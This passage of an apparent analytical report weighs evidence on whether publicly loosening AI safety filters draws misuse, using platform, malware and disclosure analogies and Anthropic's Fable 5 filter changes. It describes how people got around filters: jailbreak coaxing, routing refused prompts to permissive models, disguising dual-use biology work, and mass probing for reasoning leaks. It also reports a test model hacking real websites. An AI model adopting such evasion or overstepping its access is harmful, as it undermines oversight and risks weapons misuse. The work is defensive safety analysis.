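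The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted more than 26,000 uses of the anti-Black slur in the week after the purchase, three times the 2022 average. Hickey and colleagues found a much smaller rise over the longer period.

| Period after the purchase | Increase in use of the anti-Black slur |
|---|---|
| First 12 hours | About 500% |
| First week | About 200% |
| Average up to June 2023 | 42% |

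The three figures use different baselines, and the last includes only posts that software rated as toxic, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact rate of decline.

A small group may have produced much of the initial surge. Roth called it "a focused, short-term trolling campaign" and said Twitter had removed 1,500 accounts (Prakash, 2022, *Twitter's own head of safety reported a 'surge in hateful conduct'*). Many of these accounts belonged to repeat offenders, so there were fewer people than accounts. Roth also traced most of the hateful tweets to about 300 accounts, nearly all of them inauthentic. He had an interest in making the problem look small, but if he was right, a count of posts greatly exaggerates how many people reacted to the news.

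### What lasted, and who was responsible

The lasting increase probably reflects real changes at Twitter as well as the news. Hickey and colleagues estimated that hateful posts, across all the slurs they tracked, rose by about 50%, from 2,179 a week to 3,246, while ordinary posts increased by 8%. During those months, most of Twitter's staff left and the company reinstated influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate. In April 2023, it also removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy.

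Posts with an anti-transgender slur rose by 260%, more than posts with other kinds of slur. But in April, the beer brand Bud Light also provoked a boycott by featuring a transgender woman in an advertisement. Hickey and colleagues left out the worst week for each kind of slur, but excluding one week may not remove the boycott's whole effect. They decline to attribute the increase to any particular policy.

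Most of the extra abuse seems to have come from people who were already on the platform. Miller (2023), in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over*, compared tweets from June 1 to October 26, 2022, with tweets from the next 15 weeks. The weekly average of plausibly antisemitic tweets rose from 6,204 to 12,762. Only 3,855 of the 146,516 accounts that posted them had joined in the ten days after the takeover. Miller sees these newcomers as some evidence that publicity about the takeover drew people to join or return, but notes that they were a small proportion of the total. To account for the whole increase, each newcomer would have had to post about 26 antisemitic tweets, whereas the average account in the study posted about two. The count of newcomers excludes anyone who joined later or returned to an old account.

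An earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. This probably overstates how much a typical hateful user changed, because the sample included people who posted hateful tweets only during the surge. Still, it shows that some existing users became more hateful, which fits the small number of newcomers in Miller's data.

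Barrie measured the audience instead, using 961 accounts close to far-right networks that had paid for verification in November 2022. After the takeover, their tweets got 70% more retweets, allowing for how much each account posted, compared with 28% more for 933 other accounts that had paid for verification. Retweets of the far-right accounts were therefore about a third higher than the general rise would explain. Barrie attributes this to sympathetic users who became active because of Musk's public statements, but acknowledges that Twitter's ranking algorithm may have contributed. People who paid for verification within weeks of the takeover, and their followers, may also have been unusually enthusiastic about Musk.

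Measurement problems affect all these figures. People also use slurs when they quote, condemn or reclaim them, and a public argument about slurs produces more such posts. When Hickey and colleagues read 100 posts containing words on their list, only 44 were clearly harmful. After they filtered posts by toxicity and removed sexual content, 91 of 100 were. The early press figures came from word counts, so they may overstate the increase in abuse. Studies that collect tweets weeks later also miss those that Twitter has deleted. If Twitter deleted fewer hateful tweets after the takeover, these studies would find more of them even if people wrote no more than before.

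Musk had also made a promise in the opposite direction, to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". In the 2025 study, coordinated groups of accounts were about as active after the purchase as before. Posts with tags for cryptocurrencies and stocks, which spammers often use, had been declining but began to rise. Layoffs among the staff who removed bots may explain this. Spammers can also see whether their accounts survive, so they have little reason to act on a promise.

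The people who reacted within hours to Twitter's change of owner resemble the curious testers described in the first section more than criminals or state groups. Posting a slur takes seconds and succeeds as soon as the post appears, but misusing an AI model rarely works that quickly. A loosened AI filter might therefore attract a similar burst of casual testing, but the burst would be weak evidence of how many capable attackers had started work.

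### Meta's looser rules in 2025

The closest parallel to an AI company announcing a looser filter is an announcement by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, published on January 7, 2025, announced that Meta would allow more speech and rely less on automatic enforcement. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user to report a post before acting. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists two policy changes and two feed algorithm changes from this announcement, all worldwide.

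Meta announced and made many changes at once, so a rise in abuse after January 7 could come from the changes, the announcement or both. There was no period after the loosening when users could learn of it only from their own experience. The changes were also global, so no unaffected country can serve as a comparison.

Meta's enforcement reports from before and after that date are also hard to compare. If automatic systems check for fewer kinds of violations, the company removes fewer posts even when people write more abusive ones. Meta also checks a sample to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. This avoids the problem with removals, but the estimate depends on the rules in force at the time.

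After loosening its rules, a company can report lower prevalence even if users see more of everything it used to prohibit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 of every 10,000 views went to posts that broke the old rules, and that the new rules allow the posts behind 3 of those views. If the newly allowed posts and the still-prohibited ones each increase their share of views by 50%, posts that break the old rules now get 12 of every 10,000 views. The company, counting only posts that break the new rules, would report a fall from 8 to 7.5.

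A change to the feed can also alter prevalence, because it changes which posts people see without changing what they write. An independent study would need to sample posts from before and after January 7, score them by the same rule, and count them regardless of how many people saw them. This would measure the total effect of Meta's decision. To isolate the effect of the announcement, researchers would also need a group of users who were subject to the new rules but had not heard about them.

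### Microsoft's block on Office macros

Microsoft, by contrast, announced more protection, but then briefly reversed the change. Criminals had long emailed Office documents containing macros (small programs inside a document) that installed malware if the recipient allowed them to run. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block an old kind of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced the same for macros written in VBA, the main Office macro language, in files from the internet. The VBA block began to reach users on April 12.

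Proofpoint, an email security company, found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. It counted just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October and just over 21 in June, according to Computer Weekly. Attackers moved to file types that the new block did not stop as easily. The Record reports that Proofpoint saw use of ISO files, which package other files together, rise by 150%, and use of Windows shortcut files rise by 1,675%. The second figure is so large partly because few attackers had used shortcuts before.

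This is strong evidence of displacement. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* supports the same conclusion. It reports a 173% increase from 2021 to 2022 in cases and submitted samples involving container files. The center helps US state and local governments respond to attacks, so it sees different victims from Proofpoint's customers. Neither set of figures shows whether total attacks fell. A company that counted only macro attacks would have thought its users were much safer than they were.

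It is less clear how much of the shift came before the block took effect. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint tracked had used ISO files since January, and at least ten had used shortcut files since February. The VBA block began in April, so some groups seem to have prepared for it. But they may also have been reacting to the earlier announcement about Excel macros, or trying methods that worked better for other reasons. Proofpoint's analysts also chose which campaigns to examine, and a few busy groups could alter the totals by changing their habits.

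The speed of the response varied with attackers' resources. In a later overview, Proofpoint observes that some of the more sophisticated criminals can develop and test new methods, and that others adopt them within weeks or months. An announcement may therefore influence many attackers who never read it but copy someone who has.

### Did attackers return during the reversal?

On July 6, 2022, a user asked in a comment on Microsoft's website whether the company had removed the block. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the removal had begun and apologised for starting before the notice was ready, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022). By July 11, Microsoft had officially described the reversal as temporary. It resumed the block on July 20, according to the notice archived in Cloudscout's *Microsoft Office default change* (2022).

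For a short time, Microsoft had loosened a protection without telling anyone. This would be a good test of whether attackers discover a silent loosening, but Proofpoint's published counts end in June, so they don't cover a possible brief return to macros in July. A lasting return is very unlikely, since IBM recorded 93% less spam with malicious VBA macros in 2023 than in the year before, and almost none after late March.

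Attackers had little reason to go back to the old method, because they had already switched to others that worked and Microsoft made clear within days that the old one would soon stop working again. A permanent loosening would make switching back more worthwhile. The Microsoft case therefore shows that attackers may leave a method quickly and stay away through a short reversal, but it can't be used to predict what they would do if a company announced that it had removed a protection permanently.

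Microsoft's unannounced change supports the argument in the theory section that honest users will soon reveal a silent loosening. One such user noticed the change and asked about it in public, and others spread the news.

### When a software flaw becomes public

When someone publishes a software flaw before a patch is available, many more attackers learn where to look, but the software is just as weak as it was the day before. This makes such disclosures an almost pure case of news without a change in protection.

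Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, summarise their earlier study *Before We Knew It*, which used data from 11 million computers running products from the security company Symantec. They looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is made public. They started with flaws already in public databases, identified malicious files that exploited them, and then searched older download records to find when each file first appeared.

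The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used between 2008 and 2011, before the flaws were made public. Attacks on each had gone on for an average of 312 days before publication. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After publication, the volume of attacks increased by up to 100,000-fold, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malware exploiting these flaws appeared each day.

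Part of this increase may not be real. Criminals often repackage one piece of malware to look like many, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains such a large increase. Detection also improves once security companies know about a flaw. Searching old records reduces this problem, because a file identified in 2011 counts as an early attack if someone downloaded it in 2009. But a file that disappeared before any security company learned to recognise it would not appear in the data, so the count of early attacks is probably too low. An increase in attacks can also lead to disclosure, since defenders are more likely to discover and publish a flaw when attackers begin to use it widely.

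Even with these caveats, the results suggest two groups of attackers. The first group found or bought knowledge of a flaw and used it quietly for months, so they learned nothing from its publication. The second group was much larger and joined in only after publication. The payoff example in the theory section predicted a similar division between attackers who search for themselves and those who wait for news. But a published flaw helps attackers more than news of a loosened filter does, because it usually comes with technical details and sometimes a working attack.

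### Separating the news from the patch

Most flaws become public together with a patch, which protects users who install it but also shows attackers what was wrong. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to separate these two effects. They used 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them was suspicious and could not come from honest users testing limits.

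The researchers counted attacks on 328 flaws over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. To account for any general rise in attacks, they compared the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret. By this comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48, while releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also made it public, increased them by 0.25.

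The estimate for publication is more reliable than the one for patches. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication still increased attacks, though by only 0.11 a day. Patching a public flaw, however, appeared to increase attacks by 0.17 a day instead of reducing them. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks, so a few of them could sway the results. Honeypots record many crude, automated attacks and few that target a particular organisation. A recorded attempt might also have failed against a real computer.

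Patches seem to have helped attackers work faster. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available, compared with 40 days when none was. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches give attackers information they can use to build tools. An AI company could face the same problem when it retrains a filter, because announcing what the new version catches also reveals what the old one missed. The risk is smaller for a filter that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can replace the old version everywhere at once.

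### How much detail, and how fast

Publishing more detail appears to change when attacks happen more than how many there are. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws by researchers. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target systems. But it did not affect the total volume of attacks, according to a Temple University summary of the study. Attackers concentrated their activity early in a flaw's life and lost interest sooner.

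This result qualifies the very large increases that Bilge and Dumitras found. They compared publication with no publication, whereas this comparison was between two amounts of detail. If filters work in a similar way, saying less about a loosening might delay misuse without preventing it. A delay helps with software because users install patches in the meantime. It would help with an AI filter only if the company used the time to find and correct mistakes in the new version.

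Attackers have often reacted to the publication of security flaws within weeks. Bilge and Dumitras tracked the exploitation of flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 42% of them had an exploit in circulation within 30 days. The security company VulnCheck found evidence that 28.96% of known exploited flaws in 2025 had already been exploited by the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024, according to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*.

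These percentages are shares of the flaws known to have been exploited, not of all flaws. Better monitoring could also raise the figure by revealing early attacks that investigators would once have missed, even if attackers were no faster. If the increase is real, a growing minority of attacks do not depend on the public notice. For the other 71% of these flaws in 2025, the first evidence of exploitation came after the notice, when attackers could have learned from it.

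## AI safeguards loosened in public in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have also publicly changed their filters, and Anthropic's changes to its Claude Fable models are the best documented. The company released Fable 5 with an unusually strict filter, made part of it stricter, and then loosened it in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked | Strict from the start |
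| June 12 | Suspended the model after a US government order | No access |
| July 1 | Restored the model with a new cybersecurity filter | Stricter on cybersecurity |
| August 7 | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the filter | Looser on biology |
| September 1 | Released Fable 5.1, which may search for software vulnerabilities | Looser on cybersecurity |
| November 9 | Released Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests | Looser, but possibly under the same rules |

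### A strict launch

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a filter blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

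Earlier Claude filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it was blocking much more because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

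Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter, but the company later said this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its public remarks at launch had already given attackers reason to expect that it would loosen the filter.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This lets its staff look for attacks spread over many requests and attacks that the filter missed.

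### Jailbreak claims and a suspension

People began attacking the strict filter almost immediately. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got around Fable 5's restrictions, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, explosives and other sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the main model into continuing after it declined, a common weakness of language models, but had not defeated the separate filters. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the filters to obtain dangerous content.

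Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the screenshots are inconclusive. But the claim shows that a prominent launch can attract curious testers even when the company advertises its strongest safeguards. If jailbreak attempts rise after a loosening, general publicity about the model may therefore explain some of the rise.

The dispute Goldman described over hidden limits on AI research also arose during launch week. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors, then reported that they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the report set off a scramble inside the White House. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.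 The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the finding did not justify a recall. It said that the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that every company's safeguards have some narrow weaknesses, so applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models, since every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. These tests show that Amazon's researchers obtained little of use to attackers, but they do not show what a determined attacker might have obtained with the same technique.

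The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the filter handles variations or new methods. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

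### The biology update of August 7

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should allow, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the filter. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

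The update was meant to let users interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic said this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and that it planned to serve people in those fields through a programme for vetted researchers.

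Attackers learned roughly how much the filter had changed and which topics were now allowed or still blocked, but not the filter's thresholds. The company's examples of allowed requests were ordinary health and education questions, far from those thresholds. The list of blocked topics may even have discouraged some attackers, because it showed that the research help they wanted was unavailable. Experts with a cover story had little to gain from the newly allowed topics.

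Press coverage reached people who never read the announcement. In *'Access versus catastrophe'*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Anthropic was loosening the guardrails on its most capable model, with the words "reopens biology" in the headline. Constantin explained that Anthropic had rewritten the safeguards rather than removed them, and that dual-use work remained blocked. Someone who saw only the headline might have expected a much larger change. Such a mistake can attract attackers even if the filter is no easier to beat, as the payoff example in the theory section showed.

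Anthropic had also changed the model that answered blocked biology requests, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A request that Fable 5 blocked in both June and August might therefore get a better answer in August. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological capability and can't help a malicious user as much. Even so, a company can weaken a safeguard by improving the fallback model, and the change won't show up in a count of fallbacks.

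### Fable 5.1 and the meaning of 60%

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. The company had made the filter more precise and changed a rule to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software. Fable 5.1 still passed exploit development, penetration testing and vulnerability scans of compiled programs to Opus models.

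In the announcement, Anthropic also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different measure. In June, the company had classed finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it on purpose, so blocking such a request was correct under the old rule. Part of the 60% therefore comes from a change in what Anthropic allows, and the company does not say in the announcement how large that part is.

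Anthropic also described its biology figure in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said that the 85% was the fall in blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. If, for example, a tenth of the original fallbacks were for dual-use research and stayed blocked, blocks on the other requests would have had to fall by about 94% for the total to fall by 85%. An outsider would need to know which description was right to estimate how far the boundary moved.

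Anthropic's September change partly reversed the position it took after the Amazon report. In June, it trained a filter to stop a technique that made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities. Two months later, it allowed the next version to look for them openly. Less capable models could already do some of this work, and Anthropic had apparently loosened the rule on one of them first. The security company MindFort writes that Opus 5, released on July 24, allowed users at every access level to search source code for vulnerabilities. Attackers looking only for simple flaws therefore gained little on September 1. A stronger model could still help attackers find flaws that weaker ones can't.

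Anthropic had introduced a 30-day data retention policy in June. In the same release, it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system was ready to store the data on infrastructure they controlled. From September, the filter therefore allowed more while Anthropic had fewer stored conversations to check for misuse the filter had missed.

Commercial pressure seems to have contributed to the loosening. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says the change answered a major criticism from developers. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. A strict filter can therefore drive away honest customers as well as attackers.

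### Did Fable 5.2 move the boundary again?

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic said the model's safeguards were as strong as its predecessor's. If the tests compared similar requests, the filter now allows many that the previous one blocked. A better-trained filter could produce this result without missing more harmful requests. But the result would look the same if Anthropic had also decided to permit some dual-use work, so these figures can't show whether the rules changed.

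Anthropic also widened access for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can also apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. To benefit from these programmes, unlike from a loosened public filter, attackers must deceive the people who vet applicants or take over an approved account.

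### What Anthropic found by the end of August

The main public evidence on misuse after the August update is Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except in one distillation case. Anthropic had not loosened its safeguards against distillation, so that case doesn't show how attackers responded to the biology update.

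This finding is reassuring about the first weeks of Fable 5 but weak evidence about the effect of the loosening. The reporting period ended at most 25 days after the August update and before the release of Fable 5.1. Investigations can also take weeks. Anthropic first acted on four of its five biology cases in May, before it released Fable 5, which mostly explains why Fable does not appear in those cases.

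A rough calculation shows that 25 days of data can reveal little. Suppose Anthropic finds biology cases at a steady rate of five in nine months, and Fable alone would normally account for that many. Anthropic would expect about half a case in 25 days and would have a 63% chance of finding none. If the August update had tripled the rate, it would still have a 25% chance of finding none. Both chances would be higher if Fable attracted fewer attackers than the other models combined.

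Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and thezvi mentions its relatively low adoption in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Attackers may have avoided it because of the price, because its filter was strict, or because other models were good enough. If other models were good enough, loosening the filter would not necessarily attract attackers.

The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and the company can miss even serious incidents in its own systems. As thezvi notes, it took a large retrospective review for Anthropic to notice that a model under test had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which the model hacked real websites. Misuse of a loosened filter is harder to recognise, because the harmful requests that get through are the ones the filter classifies as harmless.

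Anthropic's cases are selected notable ones, so they can't show how common misuse is or whether it increased. The nearest thing to a count is a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Identifying a trend would require repeating the search for the months before and after August. No later report seems to have compared harmful requests to Fable before and after the update.

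Other events that summer would complicate such a comparison, because a change in attackers' behaviour in August could have had several causes. Only about five weeks passed between Fable 5's return on July 1 and the biology update, and Opus 5 came out during that time. On August 14, Anthropic announced that its biology filters had been off for some contractors. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1.

### How experts disguised their purpose

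The five biology cases in Anthropic's report, all involving working scientists, show more about how experts deal with filters than about the August update. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

In the first case, a platform gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid users' locations and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the research as civilian, but the work would take place at a military institute.

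The platform's developer knew the scientists disliked being blocked, and built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then added a test to check that prompts Claude normally rejects went to a more permissive model. This is direct evidence of displacement between providers, and it shows the problem with measuring a filter's success by the number of blocks. Once the platform sends its riskiest requests elsewhere, Anthropic's traffic looks safer even though the research continues.

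The same platform could also send virology requests back to Claude if Anthropic loosened its rules on them. A developer who already tests what Claude refuses would learn from an announcement when to try. The platform had little reason to do so after the August update, because virology stayed blocked.

The second case shows displacement within one company. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and far less help than a stronger model could have given. If this is right, the filters reduced the harm even though they did not stop the researcher from using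 Claude.

In the other three cases, the filters allowed most or all of the work:

- In the third case, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. It took about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.
- In the fourth, a researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have produced paralysing agents.
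- In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, so that readers could not identify the agents.

Anthropic says its filter let through most of the toxin research by design, because it was built to keep novices from making known weapons. Whether these scientists got through depended on the rule the company had chosen and on whether their work looked legitimate. A credible medical purpose, an institutional setting and a few omitted details were enough to make the requests resemble ordinary science, and some may have been ordinary science.

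Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably determine intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that only programmes for vetted users can safely offer capabilities for such work. The cases support the first claim but provide less evidence for the second. The people involved were already using resellers, hidden locations and accounts under false identities, so some might have tried to deceive a vetting programme too.

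### Attackers who did not need an announcement

The distillation cases in the same report show how much probing a large organisation can do. One unnamed AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The number of requests is close to the 14,000 queries in the theory section's example of searching for a filter's boundary.

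Closing accounts did not stop such a group either. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. The attacker in the theory section's example needed 140 accounts to complete the search. These groups wanted training data rather than help with weapons, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about misuse of biology. But an organisation with their resources, like the espionage group GTG-20006, could probably detect a loosened filter within days by testing it.

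### A gap that nobody announced

The Fable updates were public from the start. Anthropic also had a much larger gap in its biology protection for about 11 months without knowing it. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes it.

Anthropic pays people, mostly through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious requests. The vendors were responsible for vetting the workers, and many did not screen well enough to keep out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic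 acknowledged that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. The table shows the sources of the transcripts it flagged as high risk.

| Source | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

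Even if all 62 of the others were real attempts at misuse, that would be about one in every two million exchanges. A filter was missing for 11 months with no announcement, and the later review found very little possible misuse. This fits the idea that many attackers do not exploit a weakness until someone tells them about it.

It also fits several other explanations. These people were doing paid work, and few of them may have wanted to misuse the model. The best models available for most of that period were also less useful for dangerous biology than Fable 5. Sonnet 5 may have missed disguised requests, which were the most important kind in the five misuse cases. Anthropic also has no comparable count from a period when the filter was working on this traffic, so it can't tell whether 62 was more than usual.

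Workers could have discovered the gap without an announcement by asking forbidden questions and getting answers. They would have had to try several times to learn that the filter was off, since filters sometimes miss things, and a worker with no harmful purpose had no reason to do so. Anthropic had closed the gap by the time the public heard about it, so attackers learned nothing from the disclosure that they could use directly.

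The gap shows the danger of controlling blocking and logging with one setting. When the Fable filter misses a request, Anthropic usually still has the conversation and may find the problem later. In the contractor traffic, nothing alerted the company to suspicious requests, so it could find them only by going back through the raw transcripts.

### OpenAI's image rules and adult content

OpenAI loosened its rules on images when it added a much better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, said publicly that the company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects towards preventing specific harms. ChatGPT would now create images of public figures, who could opt out, and would depict hateful symbols in some educational contexts.

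Fake receipts soon became one of the best-known misuses of the new generator. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, found that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier, the Financial Times reported that October. Other companies' image generators probably produced some of these receipts, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

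The new capability explains this misuse better than the announcement does. Earlier image generators were of little use for forging receipts because they were bad at producing readable text, which the new one did well. Jang's explanation concerned public figures and offensive content, and a dishonest employee could discover without reading it that ChatGPT made convincing receipts. Counts of abusive pictures of public figures from before and after the change would be a better test of the looser rules, but OpenAI does not seem to have published them.

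OpenAI's plan to allow adult content is a closer example of an announcement without a change in safeguards. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, once the company had a better way to check users' ages. OpenAI missed that date, so for at least two months people knew of the planned loosening while the old restriction remained in force. A count of attempts to get erotica during that time could have shown whether the announcement affected them, but OpenAI does not seem to have released one. There is no documented rise in misuse to attribute to the announcement.

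Such a count would also have been hard to interpret, because most people who tried early would have been adults asking for something the company had said it would soon allow. The relevant misuse, by children who get past the age check, could not begin until the feature existed.

### Grok's image editing

The largest wave of misuse in these cases followed a product change rather than an announcement that a filter would block less. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit pictures that other people had posted. Users began asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

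The center extrapolated these totals from a sample. They include images of people in revealing clothing as well as nude images, and do not separate edited photographs of real people from invented images. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but the scale of the misuse was clearly very large.

Easy access best explains the surge. Specialised websites had offered to undress people in photographs for years, but users had to find a site, upload a picture and often pay. On X, they could ask Grok directly under the victim's post, at first for free, and its safeguards often failed to stop them. Some users probably expected Grok to comply, because xAI had promoted it as more permissive than its rivals and had released a "spicy" mode for generating adult images and video in 2025. But Grok had had that reputation for months when the surge began.

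The results were also public, so anyone who saw one of these images in a reply could see the request that had produced it and know that it worked. Successful requests on X probably spread much as successful attacks did among players of Tensor Trust, and may have prompted more people to try than any company statement could have. When someone gets a dangerous answer from Claude in a private conversation, others see it only if that person publishes it.

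In January, after governments and regulators in several countries objected, X first let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, then said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The governments and regulators had noticed the misuse easily because it took place in public and its victims could complain. Misuse of a loosened biology filter is unlikely to take place in public or to have victims who can complain.

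## Testing an updated filter before release

A company may never learn of the misuse that a loosened biology or cybersecurity filter lets through, so it needs to find as many of the new version's mistakes as it can before release. It can compare the old and new versions on harmful requests it already has, and hire people to look for attacks it does not know about.

### Comparing the versions request by request

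Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. To test a filter this way, a company runs the old and new versions on the same labelled requests and examines every request that the two versions classify differently. Comparing overall catch rates is not enough, because the rate can stay the same or rise even when the new version misses harmful requests that the old one caught.

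Suppose the company has 2,000 harmful test requests, of which the old filter catches 1,960. The table shows two possible updates, with invented figures.

| Old verdict → new verdict | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught → caught | 1,930 | 1,915 |
| Caught → missed (negative flips) | 30 | 45 |
| Missed → caught | 30 | 15 |
| Missed → missed | 10 | 25 |
| Total caught by the new filter | 1,960 (98%) | 1,930 (96.5%) |

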